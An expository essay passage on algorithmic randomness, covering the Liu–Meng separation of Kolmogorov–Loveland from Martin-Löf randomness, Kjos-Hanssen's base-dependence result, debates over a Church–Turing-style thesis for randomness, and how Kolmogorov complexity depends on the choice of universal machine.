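Liu and Meng let programs supply the candidates. At level m, the test runs all programs and accepts a system from a program of d bits if it has at least 2d + m + 1 equations. It then lists the prefixes of all sequences that satisfy the system. There are 2^d programs of length d, so the total measure is at most

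Σ 2^d · 2^-(2d+m+1) = 2^-m,

where the sum runs over d = 0, 1, 2, …. A program of 100 bits, for example, must supply at least 201 + m equations.

The distribution uses infinitely many disjoint blocks. The system on block j comes from a program p_j and has r_j equations, where r_j ≥ 2|p_j| + j + 1. We choose a solution uniformly at random on each block and toss a fair coin for each position outside the blocks. The test accepts the j-th system at level j, so every sequence that satisfies all the systems lies in every level of the test and is not Martin-Löf random.

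The test works without identifying the right candidate. A gambler can run the same programs but will also find an enormous number of wrong systems. Knowing the right system for a few blocks is not enough, because a finite block can multiply the capital only by a finite amount.

### Forced answers and rank drops

Each bit the gambler reads in a block is either fair (equally likely to be 0 or 1) or forced by the bits already read. It is forced exactly when some equation, or sum of equations, contains that bit and no other unread bit.

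Suppose five bits are constrained so that x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₃ + x₄ + x₅ are both even. Adding the two sums counts x₃ twice, so x₁ + x₂ + x₄ + x₅ is also even. A gambler who reads x₁, x₂ and x₄ sees three fair bits. The gambler can then predict x₅ with certainty, even though x₃ is still unread, and then x₃ as well.

Liu and Meng call a forced answer a rank drop. We can write the system as a matrix with a row for each equation and a column for each unread bit. Its rank is the number of independent rows. Reading a fair bit leaves the rank unchanged, and reading a forced bit lowers it by one. If the gambler reads a whole block with r equations, exactly r answers are forced, whatever the order.

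Betting everything on r forced bits would multiply the capital by 2^r. To prove that no computable strategy can exploit enough of them, Liu and Meng replace each strategy with a more cautious one that wins wherever the original does. Let Q be the sum of the squares of the fractions of capital that the original strategy has staked so far. The cautious strategy divides the original's next fraction by 2(1 + Q), so the squares of its own fractions never add up to more than 1/2. If the original strategy's capital and Q are both unbounded, the logarithm of the cautious strategy's capital grows at least about as fast as (log Q)/8.

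The capital of the cautious gambler can change on fair bits and on forced bits. On fair bits, the gains and losses, measured as fractions of the capital, add up to a finite limit with probability one, because their variances add up to at most 1/2. On forced bits the gambler may guess right every time. Staking fractions a₁, a₂, a₃, … then multiplies the capital by

(1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)(1 + a₃)… ≤ exp(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …).

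The capital therefore stays bounded if the fractions staked on forced bits have a finite sum. The limit on squares does not guarantee this. For example, the squares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/6, 1/8, … add up to about 0.41, but the fractions themselves have an infinite sum, so a gambler who staked them on forced bits would win. The construction has to prevent any gambler from placing such stakes on the forced bits.

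### Hiding the blocks

Liu and Meng first list all computable strategies, which no algorithm can do. They then choose the blocks one at a time, taking the first j strategies into account when choosing block j. Every strategy therefore affects the choice of all but finitely many blocks.

For a trial number of equations r, they start with a pool of r^8 positions and a list of r^24 candidate systems. Each candidate has r equations on r² positions from the pool, and no position belongs to more than a fraction 2/r^6 of the candidates. Since the squares of the gambler's fractions add up to at most 1/2, the fractions staked anywhere in the pool add up to at most √(r^8/2). Averaged over the candidates, the total staked inside the block is at most

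(2/r^6) · √(r^8/2) = √2/r².

With r = 1,000, each block has a million positions hidden in a pool of 10^24, and the average total is about 1.4 millionths of the capital. At least one candidate does no worse than this average, and Liu and Meng choose one that works for all j strategies together.

Specifying the candidate's place on the list takes only 24 log₂ r bits, about 240 when r = 1,000. The rest of the program takes a fixed number of bits plus another multiple of log r. For large enough r, the program is therefore short enough for the test to accept the system.

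The program must also specify whether each equation's sum is even or odd. Storing these choices would take r bits, which is too many, so the program searches for the combination that gives the gamblers the least. If we average over all 2^r combinations, the bits in the block behave like fair coin tosses, so at least one combination gives the gamblers no more than the average.

### Gamblers who come back

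The splitting theorem shows that a gambler could still leave a block partly unread, learn something far ahead in the sequence, and return to the block to use what they learned. Liu and Meng prevent this by choosing pools to suit the strategies. Given fair answers, each strategy will very probably either read the whole pool or leave at least a fixed fraction of it unread. Which one happens can depend on the answers, but the same division of answer sequences works for every pool.

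If the gambler leaves a fixed fraction of the pool unread, then for most candidates the unread part of the block has many more positions than there are equations. No sum of equations involves exactly one unread bit, so the gambler very probably never meets a forced answer in that block. If the gambler reads the whole pool, it will meet forced answers, but on average it stakes only a tiny fraction on them.

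Each block j also has a time limit, and later blocks lie beyond every position that the first j strategies can reach within that limit. A gambler who reads entire pools has very probably finished block j by then and has nothing to come back to. One who leaves parts of the pools unread very probably finds no forced answers in the later blocks.

The probability of a forced answer in block j after its time limit is at most 0.08 × 2^-j. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one such answers occur in only finitely many blocks. Before the time limit, the expected total staked on forced answers in block j is at most 0.04 × 2^-j, and these bounds also have a finite sum. With probability one, then, the gambler stakes a finite total on forced answers, and the capital stays bounded. There are countably many computable strategies, so with probability one none of them wins. The resulting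 sequence is Kolmogorov–Loveland random but not Martin-Löf random.

Liu and Meng used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to help construct the distribution, develop the proof and draft the paper. A repository by Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen contains a proof of their theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Computable bets on single bits therefore don't answer Schnorr's objection. General bets avoid this difficulty because a gambler can bet directly on whether x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is even, without reading any of the three bits. Whether computable betting matches Martin-Löf's tests depends on what counts as a bet, which complicates any argument from the agreement of the other definitions.

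### Random in base 4 but not in base 2

A binary sequence also represents a real number between 0 and 1, which can be written in another base. Each base-4 digit corresponds to two bits, so the binary expansion 0.1101… becomes 0.31… in base 4. Changing the base does not affect whether a number is Martin-Löf, computably or Schnorr random. Whether the same holds for Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness was still open in 2012, when Jason Rute listed the question in *Computable randomness and betting for computable probability spaces*. A positive answer would have followed if the notion had turned out to equal Martin-Löf randomness.

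Four days after Liu and Meng posted their paper, Kjos-Hanssen (2026) showed in *Base dependence and lowness for Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness* that the base does matter, since some real number is Kolmogorov–Loveland random in base 4 but not in base 2.

In base 4, the gambler divides the capital among the four possible values of a digit and then sees the whole digit. This is equivalent to betting on two neighbouring bits in succession. Kjos-Hanssen calls a binary strategy pair-respecting if it always reads bits 2n and 2n + 1 in succession. Some base-4 gambler wins on a number exactly when some pair-respecting gambler wins on its binary expansion. Pair-respecting strategies are binary strategies, so every number that is random in base 2 is also random in base 4.

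The reverse fails because the splitting theorem needs a gambler who can read one half of the bits far ahead of the other, which a base-4 gambler cannot do because every digit reveals one bit from each half. Kjos-Hanssen therefore runs Liu and Meng's construction against pair-respecting strategies only, and puts the blocks alternately on even and odd positions. Both halves of the binary expansion then satisfy infinitely many systems with short descriptions, so neither is Martin-Löf random. By the splitting theorem, some binary gambler wins, but with probability one no pair-respecting gambler does, so the number is random in base 4.

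The alternation would not work against all binary strategies. A gambler could read every odd position and no even ones, encounter forced answers in the odd blocks, and then return to an even block with the information they revealed. Liu and Meng divide gamblers into those who read whole pools and those who leave parts unread, and this division would then give different results for even and odd pools. A pair-respecting gambler reads position 2n exactly when reading 2n + 1, so the same division works for both. In Liu and Meng's original construction, all but finitely many blocks lie on one side of any computable split, as the splitting theorem requires.

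In terms of coin tosses, the result is that for some endless series, no computable betting strategy wins when gamblers must ask for the tosses in pairs, in any order they like, but one does win when they can ask for single tosses. This dependence on how the tosses are grouped makes sense in a definition of what a particular kind of gambler can predict, but it is awkward in a definition of a random number.

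Kjos-Hanssen's proof also works with any higher power of 2 in place of base 4. He conjectures that bases 2 and 3 disagree in both directions, but his method does not cover that case. A ternary digit does not depend on a fixed number of bits, so under parity equations its value may be neither fair nor forced. Claude Fable 5.2 and ChatGPT 6 Pro sketched the proofs of the main result, and ChatGPT formalized them in Lean.

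## Whether agreement shows that a definition is right, 1991–2026

Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness turned out to be a separate notion, but definitions based on tests, program length and lower semicomputable betting strategies still pick out the same sequences. Many people treat this agreement as evidence that Martin-Löf's definition is the right one. They argue that the definitions start from different ideas about randomness, so if none of them matched the intuitive concept, they would probably pick out different sequences. Since they agree, they presumably capture what people meant by "random" before anyone defined it.

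The model for this argument is the definition of a computable function. Copeland and Shagrir's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (2019) lists four definitions that appeared independently in 1936: Turing's machines, Church's lambda calculus, Stephen Kleene's recursive functions and Emil Post's combinatory processes. Mathematicians immediately proved that all four define the same functions. According to the Church–Turing thesis, these are the functions that a person could calculate by following fixed rules, given enough time and paper.

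Gödel, however, was not convinced until he read Turing's paper, as Delahaye recounts in *Le concept de suite aléatoire et la thèse de Church* (1991). Turing had analysed what a person does when calculating. He assumed that the next step depends only on the symbols in view and the person's state of mind, and that there are finitely many such states. He also assumed that the person can see only so many symbols at once, can shift attention only so far in one move, and alters at most one symbol at a time. A Turing machine can imitate every step of anyone who works within these limits. Copeland and Shagrir therefore class Turing's analysis as a deductive argument and the agreement of the four definitions as merely inductive. But Turing admitted that his assumptions rested on intuition.

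### Delahaye's comparison

Delahaye gave the name "Martin-Löf thesis" to the claim that the intuitively random infinite sequences are exactly the Martin-Löf random ones. He regarded it as the same kind of claim as Church's thesis. Nobody can prove it, but a counterexample could refute it, as Ville's one-sided sequences refuted the corresponding claim about collectives.

He compared the evidence more cautiously than the name suggests. He found that examples support the randomness thesis better than Church's thesis, because Martin-Löf's definition correctly rejects uncountable families of sequences, such as those with every bit doubled, while there are only countably many computable functions to offer as examples. On most other points he found Church's thesis better supported. Dozens of definitions of computability agree, compared with far fewer definitions of randomness. Mathematicians had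 also several times accepted a definition of a random sequence as satisfactory and then had to give it up, which never happened with computability.

Delahaye also saw that agreement alone cannot establish either thesis. There are dozens of equivalent definitions of the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those a program can compute if it fixes the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop starts. Yet this class leaves out some plainly computable functions. Delahaye held that agreement counts as evidence only when each definition is also a plausible analysis of the concept.

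The best case for his thesis therefore combines the agreement with the separate reasons for each definition, and with the way the class survives changes of detail. Even plain complexity, which had defeated Martin-Löf in 1965, can define his sequences. Miller, in *Every 2-random real is Kolmogorov random*, reports a result he proved with Liang Yu, that X is Martin-Löf random exactly when some c satisfies

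C(X↾n) ≥ n − K(n) − c for all n.

The dips are harmless as long as they are no deeper than the information in the length n, up to a constant.

### A provable law that Ω breaks

Martin-Löf had stressed that we want random sequences to obey the laws that mathematicians actually prove to hold with probability one. Delahaye also asked whether Martin-Löf random sequences have every property that a correct formal system can prove to hold with probability one. He said a positive answer would be an extremely strong argument for the thesis.

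Martin-Löf random numbers do not always have every property that a formal system can prove has probability one. Chaitin's halting probability Ω is Martin-Löf random, but it lacks one such property. A formal system that can define Ω can also prove that being different from Ω has probability one, and Ω does not differ from itself.

A stricter definition can exclude Ω, but we can then usually define another sequence that satisfies the stricter definition, and exclude that one with a still stricter definition. Porter calls this "indefinite contractibility" in *Mathematical and Philosophical Perspectives on Algorithmic Randomness* (2012).

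Porter also challenges anyone who believes that one definition is correct to explain why its rivals are incorrect. He calls this the Justificatory Challenge. Saying that the favoured definition captures the intuitive conception of randomness helps only if that conception is precise enough to rule out the rivals, so the defender must first give a precise account of it.

Turing met a similar demand by describing a person with pencil and paper. Randomness has no obvious counterpart to that description. The idea that a random sequence is unpredictable does not settle whether a gambler must be able to calculate the stakes, and the idea that it passes every effective test does not settle whether an algorithm must be able to calculate the measures of the sets in the test.

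### Changing what counts as effective

Porter later went further and denied that the equivalence of the definitions is evidence that they capture the intuitive conception of randomness. He calls it schematic equivalence. In his view, the theorems about tests, programs and bets follow a common scheme that leaves open what counts as effective. Under a different notion of effectiveness, tests, programs and bets can agree again, but on a different class of sequences.

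Schnorr randomness is one example. Suppose an algorithm can calculate the measure of each set U_m in a test. In the earlier proof, the gambler's capital after σ was the probability that a sequence starting with σ lies in U_m. The algorithm can approximate from below both the part of U_m that starts with σ and the rest of U_m. If it has found 0.06 in the first part and 0.03 in the rest, and knows that the total is 0.10, then the first part measures between 0.06 and 0.07. The capital is therefore computable. The gambler can also calculate by what length nearly all the prefixes in U_m will have appeared, and so how fast the capital has to grow. The matching condition on bets, which Zaffora Blando takes from Schnorr, is that no computable martingale d and computable, unbounded, nondecreasing function h satisfy

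d(X↾n) ≥ h(n) for infinitely many n.

The construction of short programs changes in the same way. The programs for each m have a total probability of 2^m times the measure of U_2m. If these measures are computable, so is the probability that the resulting machine halts when its input comes from coin tosses. Rod Downey and Evan Griffiths proved that a sequence is Schnorr random exactly when no prefix-free machine with a computable halting probability compresses the sequence's prefixes by an unbounded number of bits.

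We can also weaken the requirement by giving every algorithm the answers to the halting problem. Every step of the proofs still holds, and the sequences that still count as random are called 2-random. Ω is not 2-random, because an algorithm with those answers can calculate its digits.

| Notion | Tests it passes | Programs | Bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnorr random | Those whose sets have computable measure | No unbounded savings on any machine with a computable halting probability | No computable martingale wins at a computable rate |
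| Martin-Löf random | All Martin-Löf tests | No unbounded savings on a universal prefix-free machine | No lower semicomputable martingale wins |
| 2-random | All tests that algorithms can list using the halting answers | No unbounded savings, even using the halting answers | No martingale wins that algorithms can approximate from below using the halting answers |

Agreement within a row cannot be a reason to prefer that row to the others. I think this rules out using agreement to single out Martin-Löf randomness. The agreement is still substantial, because it shows that passing tests, being incompressible and being unpredictable are equivalent once we fix a suitable standard. Porter likewise thinks schematic equivalence gives the many definitions a conceptual unity.

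The scheme does not work automatically, however. Mathematicians have found tests that match computable randomness, but each test must come with a computable probability distribution ν such that the set of sequences in U_m that start with σ has measure at most 2^-m ν(σ). Dividing ν(σ) by 2^-|σ| gives a computable martingale. The test therefore already contains a betting strategy, so its agreement with the betting definition is less impressive.

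### Another route to 2-randomness

2-randomness also has a definition that does not mention the halting problem, which counts against a possible objection that the rows of the table are only variations on Martin-Löf's idea and agree because the same proofs work for all of them. Martin-Löf's first attempt required C(X↾n) ≥ n − c for all n, which no sequence satisfies. Loveland suggested requiring it only for infinitely many n. Martin-Löf showed that almost every sequence satisfies this weaker condition and that all sequences satisfying it are Martin-Löf random. Schnorr showed that some Martin-Löf random sequences do not satisfy it.

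The sequences that satisfy Loveland's condition are exactly the 2-random ones. Miller proved that every 2-random sequence satisfies it. André Nies, Frank Stephan and Sebastiaan Terwijn had already proved the converse, and they found their own proof of Miller's result.

The proof of the converse uses the same feature of plain complexity that causes the dips. Suppose X is not 2-random. Then for any s, an algorithm given the halting answers can print some prefix x of X from a program p that is s bits shorter than x. An ordinary machine can only approximate those answers, by running programs for a while and noting which have halted. We give it p followed by the bits of X that come after x. The machine runs its approximation for as many steps as its input has bits, finds p at the start of the input, prints x and copies the remaining bits.

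The length of the input determines how long the machine runs the approximation. If the input is long enough, the approximation includes every answer that p needs, so the output is correct. Every sufficiently long prefix of X therefore has a program about s bits shorter than itself. This holds for every s, so for any c only finitely many prefixes satisfy Loveland's condition.

If agreement between definitions with different origins showed that they had captured the intuitive concept, this theorem would be evidence for 2-randomness, and the earlier theorems would be evidence for Martin-Löf randomness. But the two notions differ, since Ω is Martin-Löf random and not 2-random. This seems to me a better objection to the argument from agreement than the table is, because Loveland was trying to repair a condition on program length, not to change what counts as effective.

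### Judging a definition by a theorem

In *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016), Porter proposes judging definitions of randomness by whether they capture a notion of "almost everywhere typicality", rather than by whether they capture the intuitive conception. Many theorems of analysis hold almost everywhere, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero. For each such theorem, we can ask which points are never exceptions when the functions involved are computable.

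Henri Lebesgue proved that a nondecreasing function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a derivative at almost every point. Brattka, Miller and Nies (2011) proved in *Randomness and Differentiability* that a number z is computably random exactly when every computable nondecreasing function has a derivative at z.

Slopes are connected to betting because they form a martingale. The function x² rises by 1 between 0 and 1, so its average slope on that interval is 1. Its average slopes on the left and right halves are 0.5 and 1.5, which also average to 1. This is the fairness equation, with halves of intervals in place of coin tosses. We can, after some adjustments, turn a computable martingale that wins on z into a computable nondecreasing function whose slopes near z are unbounded, so the function has no derivative at z. The proof of the other direction must also show that a gambler can profit when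 the slopes oscillate without converging.

Martin-Löf randomness matches a larger class of functions, those of bounded variation, whose total movement up and down is finite. Brattka and colleagues show that z is Martin-Löf random exactly when every computable function of bounded variation has a derivative at z, a result they trace to work that the constructive mathematician Osvald Demuth published in 1975. Any function f of bounded variation is the difference between two nondecreasing functions, V and V − f, where V(x) is the total movement of f up to x. The larger class needs a stronger notion of randomness because V, like the capital in Schnorr's martingale theorem, is lower semicomputable but may not be computable. An algorithm can find lower bounds for V by measuring f at more and more points, but it may be unable to determine how much movement it has missed in between.

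If we allow every computable function that is differentiable almost everywhere, the matching notion is weak 2-randomness. In a test for this notion, the measures of the sets must tend to zero, but not necessarily at a computable rate. Weak 2-randomness lies strictly between Martin-Löf randomness and 2-randomness.

In *Computable randomness and monotonicity*, Galicki (2015) extended the result about computable randomness from functions on a line to monotone functions in any number of dimensions. Researchers have also matched definitions of randomness to the ergodic theorem, which van Lambalgen had thought might be an exception to Martin-Löf's definition. The theorem is that when a point moves repeatedly by a rule that preserves probabilities, the fraction of time it spends in a given set approaches a limit for almost every starting point. Vladimir V'yugin proved that this holds for every Martin-Löf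 random starting point if the rule and the set are computable, and Johanna Franklin and Henry Towsner proved that for any other starting point it fails for some computable rule and set. For "mixing" rules, which stir the points thoroughly, Gács, Mathieu Hoyrup and Cristóbal Rojas found that the matching notion is Schnorr randomness.

In his thesis, Porter says that such definitions have a "calibrative" role, because they show how much randomness a theorem requires, which varies from theorem to theorem. He concludes that no definition both yields a definite collection of random sequences and captures everything that mathematicians have found significant about randomness, a view he calls the No-Thesis Thesis.

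Delahaye's proposal replaces a vague standard with questions that mathematicians can answer, but somebody still has to choose the theorems, and not every theorem will do. *On the close interaction between algorithmic randomness and constructive/computable measure theory* (2018) points out that the strong law of large numbers does not characterize any notion of randomness. The doubled sequence obeys it, for instance. A defender of Delahaye can count the theorems on bounded variation and on the ergodic theorem as further definitions that agree with Martin-Löf's. They are good evidence that Martin-Löf's class is mathematically important, but the theorems matched with other notions are equally good evidence that those notions are important.

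### More than one acceptable definition

In a 1989 letter that Delahaye prints, Schnorr, who had proposed a rival to Martin-Löf's definition, wrote that he did not think there was a simple natural concept of a random sequence. He compared Martin-Löf's notion to functions that may be undefined for some inputs and his own to functions defined everywhere, neither of which is the one true meaning of "computable function". Delahaye found the comparison unconvincing because Church's thesis covers both kinds of function without conflict. He preferred a comparison with convergent sequences of real numbers, which mathematicians can make effective in several ways, none definitively better than the others. He still thought Martin-Löf's definition was the best compromise.

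Zaffora Blando considers the theses for Martin-Löf, Schnorr and weak 2-randomness, finds all three inadequate, and recommends pluralism. Daniel Osherson and Scott Weinstein had argued for weak 2-randomness by asking what a learner could recognize from longer and longer prefixes of a sequence. Zaffora Blando notes that their objection to Martin-Löf's definition resembles Schnorr's, since both appeal to what an observer can find out. However, Schnorr's argument leads to a weaker definition than Martin-Löf's, while Osherson and Weinstein's leads to a stronger one.

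In *A Church-Turing Thesis for Randomness?* (2021), Johanna Franklin looks at three properties that we would like a random sequence to have. She finds that Martin-Löf random sequences do not necessarily have them to a greater degree than other kinds, and doubts that a consensus on any such thesis is likely. She discusses computational weakness, the idea that a random sequence should be of little use for computing anything else. Ω is far from weak in this sense, since its digits can be used to solve the halting problem. Antonín Kučera and Gács proved that every infinite sequence is computable from some Martin-Löf random one. Franklin and Keng Meng Ng defined a slightly stricter notion, difference randomness, which includes exactly those Martin-Löf random sequences that cannot be used to solve the halting problem.

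### Carnap's criteria and the separation of 2026

By Carnap's criteria, Martin-Löf's definition can be a good explication without being uniquely correct. The rival definitions are all exact, but Martin-Löf's is simpler than Schnorr's, as Schnorr conceded in his letter, and it has a universal test. It is also fruitful, and I think the agreement between definitions counts as part of that fruitfulness. The equivalence theorems let us turn a fact about tests into one about programs or bets, whether or not those definitions match anyone's intuition. Martin-Löf's definition is also useful in physics, where people often say that the world is typical. *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality* (2026) points out that a statement about almost all possible worlds does not define what it means for the actual world to be typical, and uses Martin-Löf randomness to state a law that excludes a precisely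 defined set of worlds.

The definition is weakest on similarity, where critics call it both too broad and too narrow. It accepts Ω, which contains the answers to the halting problem, and it rejects some sequences on which no computable betting strategy can win.

Liu and Meng's separation makes the second complaint harder to answer, because Delahaye's side can no longer count Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness as another equivalent definition. It also shows how much can depend on what "winning" means. Sam Buss and Mia Minnes had studied computable gamblers who toss coins to decide whether to bet. Zaffora Blando let such gamblers read the bits in any order and proved that the result is Martin-Löf randomness if winning means having unbounded expected capital, but Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness if it means having unbounded capital with probability one. Since the two notions differ, there are sequences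 on which some gambler of this kind has unbounded expected capital but none has unbounded capital with probability one.

Kjos-Hanssen's results give some support to Martin-Löf randomness. Whether a function has a derivative at a number does not depend on the base in which we write the number, and Brattka and colleagues used this to prove that computable randomness does not depend on the base either. No base-independent property can be equivalent to Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness in both base 2 and base 4, because the two versions differ. By both Porter's and Delahaye's standards, this makes Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness a poor candidate for the definition of a random real number.

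Kjos-Hanssen also proved that any noncomputable set, given to the gamblers as extra information, lets them win on some sequence that was Kolmogorov–Loveland random without it. The same is true of computable randomness but not of Martin-Löf randomness, since some noncomputable sets do not help against any Martin-Löf random sequence. In this respect, Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness is more like computable randomness than Martin-Löf randomness, to which it had seemed so close.

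The separation also makes the original agreement a little more impressive, because it shows that plausible definitions can come very close without coinciding. But it doesn't help us choose between the rows of the table. In 1991 Delahaye guessed that his thesis might have the same standing as Church's in thirty or fifty years. Thirty-five years later, Martin-Löf's definition is still the usual starting point, but the case for calling it the only correct one is weaker than it looked then.

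## The choice of universal machine, 1965–2026

None of the definitions of a random infinite sequence depends on the choice of universal machine, but the complexity of a finite string can depend on it a great deal. Suppose that on a universal prefix-free machine U, the shortest program for a string x has 40 bits and the shortest program for a string y has 60. Define a machine V that prints y on the one-bit program 0 and, when the program begins with 1, runs U on the remaining bits. V can do everything U can, so it is also universal. On V, the shortest program for y has 1 bit and the shortest program for x has 41.

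So x is simpler than y on U but more complex on V. The invariance theorem still holds, because moving from U to V adds at most 1 bit to any complexity and removes at most 59, but that is enough to reverse a difference of 20 bits. A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a weight of about 2^-K, so x is about a million times as probable as y on U, while y is about a trillion times as probable as x on V.

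In 1965, Kolmogorov doubted that the choice of machine could be made non-arbitrary, but he expected complexities measured on "reasonable" machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands (quoted in Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025, *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*). He thought this made the complexity of *War and Peace* well defined for practical purposes. His department estimated roughly one bit per character, so a novel of a million characters has a complexity of about a million bits, and a difference of a few hundred bits hardly matters.

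Hundreds of bits may be too low an estimate for the constant, which is roughly the length of an interpreter for one programming language written in another. Bauwens and colleagues recall that an interpreter for a language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes on old 8-bit computers, which suggests constants between 10,000 and 100,000 bits.

Even a difference of hundreds of bits between machines is too large when complexity appears in an exponent, as Levin pointed out. In an example from statistics, Bauwens and colleagues measure how strongly an event of complexity C and small probability P counts against a hypothesis by multiplying P by 2^C, because there are about 2^C events at least as simple, any of which would have looked remarkable. For an event of complexity 100 and probability 2^-1000, the result is 2^-900. For one of complexity 1,000 and probability 2^-2000, it is 2^-1000,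 which is stronger evidence. But if another machine adds 200 bits to the complexity of the second event and none to that of the first, the second result becomes 2^-800, which is weaker evidence than the first. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of basing a standard of proof for the courts on any specific complexity function.

### Which results survive a change of machine

Researchers deal with the dependence on the choice of machine by proving theorems that hold for every universal machine, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes. Many of these theorems meet a stricter condition called O(1)-robustness, which means they stay true when the complexity function changes by a bounded amount. The Levin–Schnorr condition for randomness is O(1)-robust. So is the statement that describing two strings x and y together, each at most n bits long, takes at most C(x) + C(y) + O(log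 n) bits, since any bounded change can be included in the O(log n) term.

Some familiar results are not O(1)-robust until we reword them. The statement "C is not computable" is not robust, because a bounded change can make some noncomputable functions computable. But its proof shows that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of C, and this stronger statement is O(1)-robust. Similarly, the statement that for every n some n-bit string has complexity at least n is true on every machine, because there are too few shorter programs, but it becomes false if we subtract a large enough constant from C. Usually we need only the robust version, that for some fixed c, every length n has a string with complexity at least n − c.

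Proofs in combinatorics sometimes do need the exact version. One example is the proof that 1,000 players can play a tournament, each meeting every other once, in which no 22 players can be ranked consistently by their games against each other. If a tournament has such a group, we can list its players in ranked order, using 10 bits for each name, or 220 bits in all. The list replaces the results of their 231 games and saves 11 bits, so an incompressible tournament should contain no such group. But a universal machine may need more than 11 extra bits to decode the list, which would cancel the saving. Bauwens and colleagues recommend using a machine built only for decoding such lists. It need not be universal, because the conclusion does not involve complexity. On that machine the argument is just a count of how few tournaments contain such a group.

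In other cases, the answer depends on the machine. Andrei Muchnik and Semyon Positselsky studied the set of pairs (x, n) for which K(x) is less than n. Anyone who could look up membership in this set could solve the halting problem. Muchnik and Positselsky asked whether an algorithm can take any program and produce, before any lookups are made, a finite list of pairs to look up and a table that shows from the answers whether the program halts. Such an algorithm exists for some universal prefix-free machines but not for others.

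The digits of Chaitin's halting probability Ω depend on the choice of universal machine, but Ω is random whichever one is used. On V, the program 0 contributes 1/2 to the halting probability, and the programs that begin with 1 contribute half of U's Ω, so the binary digits of V's Ω are a 1 followed by the digits of U's. A similar construction can produce any other beginning. For example, suppose a machine halts on the five programs from 0000 to 0100, runs U on whatever follows 0101, and never halts on anything else. Its halting probability is 5/16 plus one sixteenth of U's Ω, which in binary is 0101 followed by the digits of U's Ω.

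We could set the first million digits of Ω by choosing the machine, but not all of its digits, and putting finitely many digits in front of a random sequence leaves it random. Bauwens and colleagues find it more natural to treat Ω as a class of numbers, one for each universal prefix-free machine. The class consists of exactly the numbers between 0 and 1 that are Martin-Löf random and lower semicomputable, a description that doesn't mention universal machines.

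### Attempts to remove the choice

One could try to exclude strange machines by setting a stricter requirement. Kolmogorov required the machine to be optimal, meaning that no other machine gives complexities lower by more than a constant. Solomonoff required it to be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other machine if we add a fixed prefix to that machine's programs. Every universal machine is optimal, but some optimal machines are not universal. For example, suppose we take an optimal machine for plain complexity and put 1 in front of every program of odd length and 01 in front of every program of even length. The new machine is still optimal, because no program has grown by more than two bits. But all its programs have even length, so no fixed prefix lets it imitate a machine that accepts programs of every length.

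Bauwens and colleagues prove that for every optimal machine D there is a universal machine that gives each string the same complexity as D does, so requiring universality excludes no complexity function. On D, a program that begins with a long enough run of zeros is never the shortest for its output, because the program can be compressed, which gives the output a shorter description. We can therefore reassign all programs that begin with this run to a universal machine, and if the run is long enough, no complexity changes. Applied to the example, this gives a universal machine on which every string has even complexity. A similar construction gives a universal machine on which every complexity is odd.

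Others have proposed particular machines. Levin published a construction that he expected to agree with other natural ones to within a few hundred bits, perhaps even several tens. Chaitin used a version of the programming language LISP. John Tromp used combinatory logic, a minimal language in which programs apply a few basic functions to one another, and wrote a universal program in 425 bits. This let him replace unknown constants with numbers. He proved that, on his machine, describing x and y together takes at most 1,876 bits more than describing x and then describing y with the help of a shortest program for x.

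Explicit constants are useful, but a short universal program does not make a language natural, because we have to measure the program's length in some language. V, for instance, needs only one bit to start imitating U. According to Bauwens and colleagues, nobody else seems to have made essential use of Levin's machine or Chaitin's.

In *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible*, Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines can imitate one another, expecting unnatural ones to be hard to imitate. Suppose machine U has no program shorter than 60 bits for a string y, while machine V outputs y on input 0 and imitates U after reading a 1. If U imitates V after reading some prefix, that prefix followed by 0 is a program for y on U, so the prefix must have at least 59 bits.

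Müller turned this asymmetry into a random walk on universal machines. At each step, fixing the first bit of the current machine's program as 0 gives one new machine, and fixing it as 1 gives another. At least one of the two is universal. If both are, the walk moves to either with probability 1/2. Otherwise it moves to the universal one. From V the walk always moves to U, because after a 0 V can only print y. Getting from U to V takes at least 59 steps. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, that share would measure how natural the machine is. These shares, called a stationary distribution, could then be used as weights to average a string's probability over all machines.

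Müller proved that this walk has no stationary distribution. He constructed a sequence of universal machines M_1, M_2, M_3, … in which each treats almost every beginning of its program as an instruction to imitate the next machine. He compares them to a computer virus because each imitates many slightly modified copies of itself. If the chances of leaving the sequence at successive machines were 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, they would add up to 1/2, so a walk that entered the sequence would have at least an even chance of never leaving. When the chances shrink fast enough, the walk has a positive probability of continuing along the sequence forever, so it doesn't settle into a stationary distribution.

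He also gives a simpler argument based on renaming. Let U′ be the machine that runs U and then exchanges x and y in the output. On U′, the shortest program for y is 40 bits long and the shortest for x is 60. If we make the same exchange in every machine's output, any machine that imitated another still does, so U and U′ must have equal shares. There are infinitely many computable ways to permute the strings, which produce infinitely many machines with equal shares. If those shares were positive, they would add up to more than 1, so they would all have to be zero.

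Restricting the walk to a smaller set of machines can produce a stationary distribution, but permuting the outputs of all the machines in the set produces another set that is equally justified. Müller argues that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the choice of machine will meet the same ambiguity. He doesn't prove this, and one could reply that strings have structure that most permutations don't preserve, such as their length and the order of their bits. But then preferring U to U′ depends on a judgment someone has to make about which features of strings matter.

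### Splitting an object into structure and noise

A bounded change in complexity can cause a much larger change in quantities defined from it, such as the amount of structure in a string. White noise on a television screen is as complex as a broadcast can be, but it has almost no structure. In 1973 Kolmogorov proposed to separate structure from noise by describing a string in two parts. The first part captures the structure by describing a finite set S that contains the string. The second captures the noise by giving the string's position in a list of the members of S, which takes log₂|S| bits.

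The table gives approximate description lengths for three sets that contain x, a typical string of 1,000 bits, exactly 700 of which are 1s. It lists them first for U and then for W, a universal machine on which describing any set with two or more members takes 50 more bits than on U. Describing x itself, or the set that contains only x, takes the same number of bits on both machines.

| Set | Bits to describe the set on U | Bits for the position of x | Total on U | Total on W |
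|---|---|---|---|---|
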